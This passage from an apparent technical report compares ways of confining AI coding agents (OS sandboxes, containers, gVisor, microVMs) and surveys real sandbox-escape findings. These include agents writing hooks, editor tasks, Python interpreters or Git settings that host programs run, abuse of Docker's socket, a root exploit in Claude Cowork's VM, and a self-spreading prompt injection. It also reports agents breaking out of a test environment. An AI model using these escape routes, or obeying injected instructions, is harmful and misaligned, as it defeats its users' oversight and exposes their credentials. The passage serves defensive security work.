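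Some fixes keep the sandbox in place. Jest has an option that avoids the file-watching service, and a tool that needs one more directory can get access to that directory alone. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Make, Node.js and the test program pytest unmodified in Sandlock once they had granted each tool access to its temporary directories. Anthropic recommends running Docker commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access.

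When a command fails, several products offer to run it again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off altogether. An attacker who has injected instructions into the agent can also exploit the offer, by having the agent request a command that is sure to fail and present the rerun as a routine fix.

In Claude Code, the model initiates the rerun outside the sandbox, and the permission mode determines who approves it. In manual mode the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", in auto mode a second model decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions no approval is needed. An existing allow rule also approves the rerun. Suppose Ana has blocked sandboxed reads of `keys.txt` but allows every `cat` command. When `cat notes.txt` fails in the sandbox, the model retries it outside, and the rule for `cat` lets it run without a prompt.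 Unless another permission rule covers the file, the command prints the tokens.

Users can turn these reruns off with a setting that Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode. Before version 2.1.285, however, a repository's settings could override this setting in a user's personal settings, so the author of a malicious project could turn the reruns back on.

Codex asks for approval from the user, or from a reviewing agent if the user has chosen one, before a command goes beyond the sandbox. In Cursor's default mode, a classifier running on a small model reviews the rerun. To judge it, the classifier can read files, such as a script that the command would start. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked.

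When the sandbox blocks a command, Gemini CLI shows a dialog listing the additional directories or network access the command needs, and approval grants only those permissions for that one run. If Ana approves network access for a package installation, the installer's scripts still can't write to her shell startup file. This seems better than rerunning the command without a sandbox, because a wrong decision exposes less and the dialog describes what the command will be able to reach as well as its text.

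## How do allowlist checks compare with containers and virtual machines?

An operating-system sandbox starts with Ana's machine and takes permissions away, while a container or virtual machine starts nearly empty and Ana adds the files and programs the agent needs. If she forgets something, the agent will usually lack a tool rather than gain access to a secret. A container or virtual machine takes more work to set up, and its protection depends on what she adds.

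### What a container separates

Containers, like Bubblewrap, rely on namespaces. Coding agents typically use Bubblewrap to make the host's own files visible to a command, whereas a container's files usually come from an image, a packaged set of libraries and tools. The container also has its own process list. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit how much memory and processor time it can use.

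If Ana bind-mounts only `/home/ana/project` into the container, the symbolic link `notes.txt` points to a path that doesn't exist in the container, so it is harmless even without a path check. If she mounts her whole home directory for convenience, `cat notes.txt` prints her tokens. In both cases, the agent can still read the file behind the hard link `todo.txt`.

All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw affects every one of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). To escape a container, an attacker needs a kernel flaw that the container's system calls can reach, or a mistake in the software that sets the container up. If Ana has shared something valuable with the container, the attacker can get it without escaping.

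Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac, Docker Desktop and similar products run them inside a Linux virtual machine (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*). An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the virtual machine and access to any folders shared with it, but not control of macOS itself.

### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host's. This kernel, called Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. When `cat` asks to open a file, Sentry receives the system call and handles it, with a helper called Gofer giving access to files. An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in Sentry first. Even then, the attacker controls only a restricted process and needs a second flaw, in the part of the host's kernel that Sentry may use. Because the host still handles some calls, *Securing Operating Systems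 Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers, which run each container in a small virtual machine.

Intercepting every call takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. The paper describes this as acceptable because its agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model reply, and file access isn't the bottleneck. A coding agent may compile thousands of files between two replies, so slower reads would probably delay it more.

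A microVM runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides a virtual disk and network card. Amazon built the best-known monitor, Firecracker, for its Lambda service. According to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026), Firecracker provides network and disk devices but no BIOS, PCI, USB or graphics processor. This leaves less code to attack, but an agent in the microVM can't use a graphics processor.

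An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still needs another flaw, in the monitor or in the host's virtualization code, to reach the host. Prasakis designs for this case by assuming that the agent already has every privilege inside the sandbox. He considers microVMs stronger than containers, but doesn't claim that they are always stronger than Apple's Seatbelt, because that depends on the attack.

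The agent may be able to find such flaws itself. Prasakis cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to leave a test environment and break into the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through the network controls, so the incident doesn't show that models can break a virtual machine monitor. But it is a reason not to assume that exploiting a sandbox flaw takes a skilled human.

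### Five kinds of confinement compared

The table assumes that Ana shares only her workspace with the container, gVisor or microVM, and that the operating-system sandbox restricts reads.

| | Allowlist sandbox | Operating-system sandbox | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limit | code in the harness | host kernel, through access rules | host kernel, through separate views | Sentry, then the host kernel | processor and virtual machine monitor |
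| Planted symlink to `keys.txt` | refused only if the check resolves links | refused | finds nothing | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| Unexpected command | runs with Ana's privileges if the filter misses it | runs within the rules | reaches only what the container has | reaches only what the container has | reaches only what the guest has |
| Exposure to kernel flaws | whole host kernel, though an attacker rarely needs a flaw | host kernel | host kernel | Sentry first, then a small part of the host kernel | guest kernel first, then the monitor or the host's virtualization code |
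| Start-up time | negligible | 6 to 30 ms | 260 to 300 ms | about 200 ms | 100 ms to a few hundred |
| Memory | negligible | small | 50 MB idle, 200 MB at peak, programs included | a container's, plus Sentry | programs, guest kernel and monitor |
| Set-up work | lists and path rules | rules, and exceptions for tools that fail | an image, mounts and logins | a container's, plus gVisor | an image, a kernel, file sharing and logins |
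| Access to Ana's tools | all | most | those in the image | those in the image, with some incompatibilities | those in the image, often without a graphics processor |

The start-up times come mostly from Wang and Zheng. On a workstation with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, they measured the 6 milliseconds shown in the table for Sandlock and roughly 260 for Docker. They also list 30 milliseconds for Bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator privileges, but don't explain how they obtained these. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start in the low hundreds of milliseconds. gVisor usually runs under a container engine such as Docker, so it would be odd for it to start faster than Docker alone, as these figures suggest. The figures are good enough to show that an operating-system sandbox starts faster than the other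 three, but not to rank those three.

Start-up time matters less if the harness keeps one container running for the whole session. Ana then waits a fraction of a second once, whereas starting a new Docker container for each of 300 commands would add about 80 seconds in total. Programs can also run more slowly in a container. In Wang and Zheng's test, the Redis database reached about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker.

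*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 512 simultaneous Docker containers running agents used about 100 GB of memory, or roughly 200 MB each. That was 5% of the memory on the NVIDIA DGX server, which had 2 TB. The tasks were mostly science questions and long documents, and a large build would need far more than 200 MB wherever it ran. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that its monitor uses less than 5 MB per microVM, but the guest's kernel and programs need additional memory.

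For an individual developer, set-up is probably the larger burden. Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The barriers they reported included difficult installation, having to recreate their shell settings, tools and logins, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and treats the results as an informal signal. His respondents probably know more about computers than most users, so the true share may be lower.

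### OpenClaw's allowlist against its Docker sandbox

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenClaw's own controls as defenses against a prompt injection that copies itself from agent to agent. The injection has to write itself into the agent's startup instructions, run its commands when the agent restarts, and pass itself on to other agents.

One control was an allowlist of six read-only commands: `ls`, `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `wc` and `date`. The other ran all tools in a Docker container and discarded the container's changes at the end of the session. The researchers tested each control with four models and nine variants of the attack, five times per combination, for a total of 180 trials per control. The table shows the share of trials in which each step succeeded.

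| Step | Neither control | Command allowlist | Docker sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes itself into the startup instructions | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| runs its commands | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| passes itself on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| all three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The two controls did equally well in the last row, but the allowlist stopped only the shell commands. The injection still got into the startup instructions in three-quarters of trials, because OpenClaw's file tool writes files without using the shell. Agents that never ran a harmful command still infected other agents, and a variant that needed no shell command would have succeeded completely.

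The test is a little unfair to path checks. The researchers restricted the shell but not the file tool, so they tested a command filter rather than a complete allowlist sandbox. A rule that stopped the file tool from changing the startup instructions would have blocked the same writes. The test also doesn't measure how easily an attacker could bypass the allowlist. Every variant used something the allowlist blocked, and the researchers reported the allowlist together with a setting that disables the shell, since both had the same effect.

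Docker's results were zero because nothing written in the container reached the host. No model could have made the injection persist there, and Zhang and colleagues call this a structural guarantee. The guarantee depends on discarding the container's changes, so it doesn't carry over directly to coding. Ana wants to keep the agent's edits, so she has to mount her workspace as writable or copy the changes out. If the workspace contains the agent's instruction file, a harmful change to that file would survive as well.

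Warnings in the agent's instructions worked less well than either control. The strictest set lowered the attack's overall success from 65% to 37%.

Few people seem to use the controls. Among 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues found three that restricted commands and none that turned on the sandbox. Published files may not be typical, and many of these were templates or backups. Users also reported problems with the approval system. One said that choosing "Always Allow" for `whoami`, which prints the user's name, had put the zsh shell on the allowlist. Another reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before switching to a weaker setting.

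### How runc exposed the host

A container's limits are only as reliable as the program that creates them, which is runc for Docker and many other systems. Because runc works with the host's files and the container's at the same time, a bug in it can give the container access to the host's files.

In CVE-2024-21626, disclosed in January 2024, runc left a handle to a host directory open while it started a container. A malicious image could set its working directory to that handle. The process then had the container's root directory but started in the host's file system and could reach the host's files. runc's developers had assumed that a working directory set by the image would always be inside the container. Version 1.1.12 closes such handles earlier and checks where the process has actually started. Codex and Cursor had a similar flaw that let the model widen the sandbox by choosing its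 working directory.

Three more flaws followed in November 2025, all involving redirected paths. To hide sensitive kernel files from a container, runc mounts the container's empty device, `/dev/null`, over them. In CVE-2025-31133, runc didn't check that `/dev/null` was still the empty device, so an attacker who had replaced it with a link could make runc mount a file of their choice with write access. CVE-2025-52565 was a similar error with the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect runc's own writes to the kernel's settings files. The flaws could let a container crash the host or run code on it. Versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 fixed all three.

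To use any of these flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container starts, for example through its image. An agent that runs commands in a container Ana started from a trusted image doesn't normally have that influence. But if she builds and runs an image from an untrusted repository, the repository's author has it. Running runc inside a microVM would contain the damage, because the flaws would then expose the guest's files and kernel instead of the host's.

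### Claude Cowork's shared disk

A virtual machine's separate kernel doesn't protect files that the host shares with the guest. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop tool for general office work, runs its agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. Each session has an unprivileged user account and a seccomp filter, and the user chooses which folders to connect. But Cowork also mounted the Mac's entire disk in the virtual machine, with write access, at a location only the guest's root account could open.

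The security company Accomplish AI disclosed the problem on 23 July 2026 under the name SharedRoot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent the agent a short message. The agent used a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become root. It could then read and write files across the Mac with the logged-in user's privileges, and no permission prompt appeared. The Hacker News lists SSH keys and cloud credentials among the files the agent could reach.

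The attack didn't break the virtual machine monitor or macOS. Cowork's designers had assumed that the agent would never become root in the guest. Because the whole disk was mounted in the guest, the guest's kernel was the only barrier between the agent and Ana's files, so the virtual machine protected them little better than a container would have.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative". According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), it reasoned that the flaw was in Linux, not Cowork, and that adopting the Linux fix would solve it. The flaw was in Linux, and an updated guest kernel does stop this attack, but Anthropic chose to mount the whole disk. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that flaws of this type regularly appear in the same part of the kernel, so a product that relies on having no such flaw is always "one bug behind".

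The Hacker News writes that about 500,000 Mac users were affected before the problem was patched, but also that Anthropic issued no patch. It adds that the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which removes the problem for most people, but that anyone who chose to run it locally was still exposed. The two statements about a patch are consistent if "patched" refers to the change of default.

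Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the rest of the disk read-only. Sharing only the connected folders is much better, because a read-only mount still exposes every credential. The company also advises Anthropic to block the kernel features that the attack used, including unprivileged user namespaces. Those changes make it harder to become root in the guest, though root access would gain an attacker little if only the connected folders were shared.

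Anthropic has a stronger case in a separate dispute about Cowork for Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin became root in the virtual machine and removed its network limits. Anthropic declined to treat this as a security issue. The attacker had to be able to run code on the host already, outside the virtual machine, whereas the attack in the SharedRoot demonstration started inside it.

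The host has to enforce read-only access to a shared folder, because an attacker may control everything in the guest. Boxlite, another microVM sandbox, was supposed to give guests read-only access to host folders. According to the flaw's record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, its underlying library couldn't share a folder read-only, so Boxlite set the restriction from inside the virtual machine after it had started. Code in the sandbox had enough privileges to remount the folder with write access.

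### Path checks around and inside a container

A container or microVM still needs a path check before it starts, to decide which folders it receives. Cowork lets an administrator list the folders that users may attach, and compares each folder's resolved path with that list so that a symbolic link or ".." can't bring in a folder from elsewhere. Anthropic advises listing working folders rather than the home folder, which contains SSH keys and shell startup files. OpenClaw's flaw with missing mount sources was an error in this kind of path check.

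Path checks are also essential if only the shell runs in the container. A confined command can create a symbolic link in the shared workspace, and the harness's file tool, which runs outside the container, may follow it. A link to `/home/ana/keys.txt` has no target inside the container, but on Ana's laptop it points to the file that holds her tokens. Running the harness's tools in the container too would remove the problem.

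Once the file tools and the shell are both in the container, a path check can't keep a file secret from the agent, because the agent can read it with `cat`. The check can still prevent mistakes, such as editing the wrong project when two are mounted. To protect something in the workspace from deliberate changes, Ana should mount it read-only. If an agent has file tools but no shell or other way to run code, the path check does limit which files it can access, and the container is a backup in case the check fails.

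### Matching isolation to the work

When Ana works on her own code and reviews changes as they arrive, an operating-system sandbox is probably enough, provided it restricts reads in her home directory and limits network access. She can keep using her own compilers and settings, and each command starts in milliseconds. The main dangers are a mistaken deletion and an injected instruction from a web page. An attacker doesn't need a kernel flaw if an injected instruction can read a token, so Ana gains more by blocking that read than by moving to a virtual machine. The harness's file tools still need path checks, since most of these sandboxes cover only shell commands.

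An untrusted repository is more dangerous because building the project or running its tests runs its author's code, so the author doesn't have to deceive the model. A microVM suits this best, with a copy of the repository, no personal credentials, and network access only to the package servers the build needs. On a Mac, Prasakis found few local microVM products made for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and his own SideKernel scored highest in his 23 tests, which measured ease-of-use features, not resistance to attack. If a microVM is too much work, an ordinary container under an unprivileged account is much better than a command filter. On Linux, the container leaves Ana's own kernel exposed, so she has to keep the kernel and runc up to date.

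In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so a command filter has to either refuse every unfamiliar command, which stops the job, or approve it, which defeats the filter. A disposable environment lets the agent run any command. *Tracekit Box* gives every job its own Firecracker microVM, which makes sense if jobs read public bug reports or install new packages. For a nightly test of Ana's own code without web access, a fresh container should be enough.

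In an unattended run, it is harder to decide what the agent may do outside the sandbox. The agent often needs a token to upload its changes, and no container or microVM limits what that token permits on the server. A token that works for one repository and expires with the job limits the damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argues that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing as agents receive more access. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it also recommends keeping credentials out of the sandbox altogether so that the agent can't leak them.

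A service that runs many customers' agents must assume that some customers will attack it deliberately, with plenty of time and as many attempts as they can pay for. With ordinary containers, one kernel flaw could expose every customer on the machine. Amazon runs Lambda on Firecracker microVMs, and Prasakis reports that the agent-hosting companies E2B and Vercel also use microVMs. According to Willison, Anthropic runs claude.ai's sandboxes on gVisor instead.

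For a new service, a microVM per customer seems the better default, because an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to compromise the virtual machine monitor. gVisor is a reasonable choice if the servers don't support virtualization. With either, each customer needs separate storage and credentials, because two microVMs that mount the same writable disk can read and change each other's files without a kernel exploit.

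## How can files written inside a sandbox affect the host?

A sandbox, container or microVM limits the processes inside it. If it shares a writable workspace with the host, programs outside can read whatever the agent writes there, and some project files contain instructions that those programs follow. Suppose Ana's agent runs in a sandbox that allows writes only below `/home/ana/project`. An injected instruction makes the agent add an editor settings file that names a program to run whenever the project opens. The sandbox allows the write because the file is in the workspace. When Ana later opens the project, her editor starts the program with her full privileges, so it can read `keys.txt` and send the tokens anywhere.

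*Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Cymulate described this kind of attack in April 2026 and confirmed it in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Pillar Security published the most detailed cases three months later.

### Seven findings in four products

Cohen and colleagues at Pillar tested Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity over several months and published seven findings on 20 July. They sorted the causes into four types: sandbox profiles that list only what to block, workspace settings that can start programs, allowlists that approve commands by name, and privileged local services that the agent can reach.

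| Product | What the agent wrote or used | What acted on it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | hook settings | Cursor's hook engine | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | a Python interpreter | the Python extension | fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings in a renamed directory | the Git extension | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | an editor task | the editor's task runner | rating lowered |
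| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's socket | the Docker daemon | fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 only |
| Codex | options of `git show` | Git | fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | macOS features that its Seatbelt profile left open | macOS | rating lowered |

Google lowered the rating of the editor-task report, as it had with the Seatbelt one, because it considered the flaw difficult to exploit. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites Neowin, Google did not patch either flaw. Pillar sells software that monitors what trusted programs do with agent-written files, so it has a commercial interest in presenting these cases as one large problem. The vendors' fixes and the official flaw records are better evidence that the individual findings were real.

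### Hooks and editor tasks

A hook is a command that a program runs automatically when a particular event occurs. Cursor accepted hooks in Claude Code's format from a file in the workspace's `.claude` folder. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that a sandboxed agent could write this file and a script beside it. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the script outside the sandbox without asking.

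Cohen's explanation is that developers secure a product's own settings folder but treat support for another product's format as harmless. The file could come from a malicious repository as well as from the agent, according to Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026), which reproduces the record of CVE-2026-48124. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5.

The Antigravity case involved tasks, which are commands that an editor runs for a project, such as a build. VS Code can run a task as soon as a folder opens, and Antigravity inherited this feature. Antigravity's file tools refused to write to `.git` and to several names in the `.vscode` settings folder, but *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the list of blocked names didn't include `tasks.json`. An injected agent could define a task there and change a second file so that the editor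 wouldn't ask before running it. Lisichkin calls `tasks.json` the one name missing from the list, but his test also wrote two other files in that folder, so other names were probably missing too.

The task ran outside both the agent's sandbox and Secure Mode when the user next opened the project. In the demonstration, the injected text made the agent finish by asking the user to restart the editor. The need to reopen the project may be partly why Google called the attack difficult, but it isn't much of an obstacle, since developers regularly do so unprompted.

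### Python environments and Git directories

A Python virtual environment is a folder with its own interpreter and libraries. Cursor includes Microsoft's Python extension, which searches for these folders when a project opens and runs each interpreter to check its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, showed that a sandboxed agent could replace an interpreter with its own program, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox. The replacement could start the real interpreter afterwards, so the extension still received a valid version number and the user saw nothing unusual.

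Blocking writes to the usual folder names, such as `.venv`, would not have helped. The extension searches up to two levels below the workspace and recognises an environment by its files rather than its name. Lisichkin got his program to run from folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`. He recommends turning off the automatic search, or preventing the agent from changing the files that identify an environment and the programs in it. The second option would interfere with ordinary work, because agents create virtual environments whenever they install Python libraries.

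NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) lists 3.1.2 as the fixed version. Cursor 3.0 fixed the hook flaw and the earlier symbolic-link flaw, but its users were still exposed to the flaw in this CVE.

A Git repository's settings can name programs for Git to run, and Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how an agent could write such settings before Cursor 2.5. Cursor's sandbox denied writes to `.git/config`, but Git can keep a repository's settings in a directory with another name and use a small file called `.git` to point to it. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, put the settings in `.git-alt`, which the rule didn't match. Cursor's Git extension noticed the new repository and ran `git status` in it, which started the helper program named in the settings.

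Cohen proposes that the sandbox follow the pointer file and protect the settings wherever they are. Cohen also proposes that the extension turn off helper programs while it examines a repository, and ask the user before trusting a repository that appeared during an agent's session. The second change matters more because it still works if the sandbox misses a directory.

### A request to Docker's daemon

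In the Docker case, the agent could affect the host without leaving a file for anyone, by sending requests to the Docker daemon through a socket, a file system entry that programs on the same machine use to communicate. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that access to this socket amounts to full control of the host because the daemon runs as root and will share any host directory with a container on request.

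*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) tested Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI on macOS, where all three sandboxes deny by default. The sandboxes blocked writes outside the workspace but let the agent start Docker's client and, with network access on, connect to the daemon. The agent asked the daemon for a privileged container that shared only a permitted directory. From inside that container, it could attach Docker Desktop's file-sharing device, which gave it read and write access to the user's whole home directory. The sandboxes did not block this because their rules did not apply to the daemon or the container.

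The three vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw:

- Cursor treated it as high severity and fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) adds that the attack needed Docker Desktop and a tool for development containers.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. It said that Codex denies access to such sockets unless the active profile allows them.
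- The Gemini CLI team said that its documentation already described the risk.

Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes the Docker issue as resolved, but Lisichkin reports a product change only at Cursor. OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the sandbox denies access to the Docker socket as described, because a user who opens the socket has chosen to allow that access. Documentation alone is a poor answer, because a user who turns on a sandbox expects it to protect the home directory.

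The remedy is to deny access to the Docker socket by default. AkitaOnRails changed his own sandbox tool to do this and to warn users who turn access on. On macOS, connecting to the socket counts as a network operation, so turning off the network also blocks it. Ana's agent then can't run tests that need a database in a container. Running Docker without root wouldn't make those tests safe to run, because the daemon would still have her account's access to `keys.txt`. The agent could run them safely with a separate Docker daemon in its own virtual machine, provided the machine shares only the workspace.

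### Why a list of protected names stays incomplete

The simplest remedy for the file cases is to list known settings files and make them read-only inside the sandbox, but these lists have failed in several ways. Antigravity's list omitted a name, Cursor's included a Git path that anyone can change, and no folder name would have been right for Python.

Claude Code had the right file name, settings.json, but versions before 2.1.2 didn't protect the file if it was missing when the sandbox started, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725 Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*. A post on DEV Community explains that the agent could create the file and add a hook, which ran on the host when the developer next started Claude Code. This is probably why Claude Code now puts an empty read-only file in place of a missing one.

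The list also depends on what else is on the machine. The security company Mindgard found that Cursor on Windows would run `git.exe`, which isn't a settings file, from the top folder of a project. Any extension Ana installs may add another file that starts a program, and the harness's programmers can't know about every such file.

Even a complete list of protected settings files would leave the source code unprotected, including the tests and build scripts that Ana runs in her own terminal. Protecting those files too would stop the agent from doing its job. Lisichkin considers a list of permitted writes stricter than a blocklist, but it would also have to allow writes to the source files.

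### Running the helpers under the same limits

Lisichkin would instead have the editor stop running agent-written settings automatically, and Cohen would run hooks inside the agent's sandbox. Sandboxing works well for hooks because it gives them the same access as a shell command. A Python interpreter can also still report its version inside the sandbox.

The problem is hard to fix because so many programs are involved. In September, according to grith, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight ways to run code in seven agents, all through the Git setting that Cohen had used. Four still worked when he published them. Each vendor has to find every place where its product runs Git, and no vendor controls what happens when Ana opens the same project in another editor.

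Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, so that a program can refuse to act on the agent's files but still act on the others. The record would have to survive copying and renaming, and someone would have to decide who counts as the creator after Ana edits a file the agent created.

For a new project, it may be easier to move the helpers into a container than to fix them one by one. VS Code can run a project's extensions there. If the agent works in the same container, the Python search, the Git extension and the tasks run there too, and a planted program can reach only what the container can access. Ana then has to run her builds and tests in the container as well.

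### Working on a copy

Ana can also give the agent a copy of the project and merge its changes after reading them. Until then, her editor never opens the agent's files, so nothing on the host acts on them. The details matter:

1. The copy should be a full clone. Git's linked worktrees, which many people use for parallel work, share their settings and hooks with the original repository.
2. The harness stops every process the agent started before it compares the two directories. Otherwise a background command could change a file after Ana has read it.
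3. The comparison treats both sides as plain files and doesn't follow symbolic links. Running `git status` in the copy could start a helper program, as in Cohen's test.
4. Ana reads the changes in a viewer that runs nothing, with new links, executable files and known settings files listed first.
5. The harness copies over only what she accepts.

Reviewing an agent's changes in Git alone can miss some of them. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't track files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore, and that an agent can delete or overwrite the history itself. Most Python projects ignore their virtual environment, so if the agent works directly in Ana's project and replaces the interpreter in that environment, the change won't appear in Git's diff. If the agent works in a separate clone, merging its changes doesn't copy the ignored folder into her project.

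The weak point is that Ana may overlook a change. She will probably notice a new `tasks.json` among three changed files, but she could easily miss one altered line in a build script when two hundred files have changed.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes such a copy without duplicating the project. It sits between the agent's commands and the machine's ordinary file system, and covers every path, not just the workspace. They connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

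When a command changes a file, YoloFS stages the change by storing the new version separately and recording its path. Suppose Ana's agent edits `main.py`, deletes `old.py` and adds `.vscode/tasks.json`. The agent's later commands run on the changed project, while Ana's editor, which runs outside the sandbox, still shows the original. The agent can't commit its changes to the real file system. At the end, Ana reviews a list of the three changes and either commits or discards them.

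YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned states, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Staging doesn't prevent files from being read, so YoloFS asks for permission before a read. Each path has one of five policies: allow, deny, ask, read-only, or ask before writing. A path without its own rule takes the rule of its nearest parent directory. If `cat notes.txt` leads to a file under the ask policy, YoloFS pauses the command and asks Ana about `/home/ana/keys.txt`. If she doesn't answer in time, it denies access. She can save her answer as a rule, which then covers every program that opens that path. Saving an answer is much more awkward with command filters. In one test,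 Codex wrapped a simple edit in a longer script and offered to remember the editing command. Accepting that offer would have allowed Codex to edit any file.

### Hidden damage and routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could read the script in advance, and in others the damage came from a compiled program with no source code.

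Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task. One deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, and Claude treated this as normal. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. No person took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many users would have caught what the agent missed.

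The second test had 112 single operations, such as copying or deleting a file. Some were outside the project or went through a symbolic link. An automated user approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
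| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS halved Claude Code's requests without making it less reliable, since the difference between 98% and 99% is a single task. Codex needed no more requests than YoloFS, but it often made two calls per task because it tried the command in its sandbox first and then asked to run it outside.

The projects in the first test had between 10 and 41 lines of code. A deleted file is easy to spot in a list of three changes, but a large build may change thousands of files, and both the agent and Ana would have to find the harmful change among them. The researchers tested YoloFS with only one model. They didn't test it against an attacker who had injected instructions into that model, and an agent under an attacker's control has no reason to undo the damage.

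In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. It runs only on Linux, as an addition to the kernel, so Ana couldn't use it directly on a Mac.

YoloFS controls only file access and leaves channels such as the Docker daemon and the network to other tools. If the agent can reach the Docker daemon, it can use the daemon to change the real file system, and YoloFS neither stages those changes nor asks about them. An agent with network access could also send away a password stored in the workspace before Ana reviewed anything, because operations inside the project needed no permission in the tests. Discarding the session would restore every file, but she would still have to replace the password.
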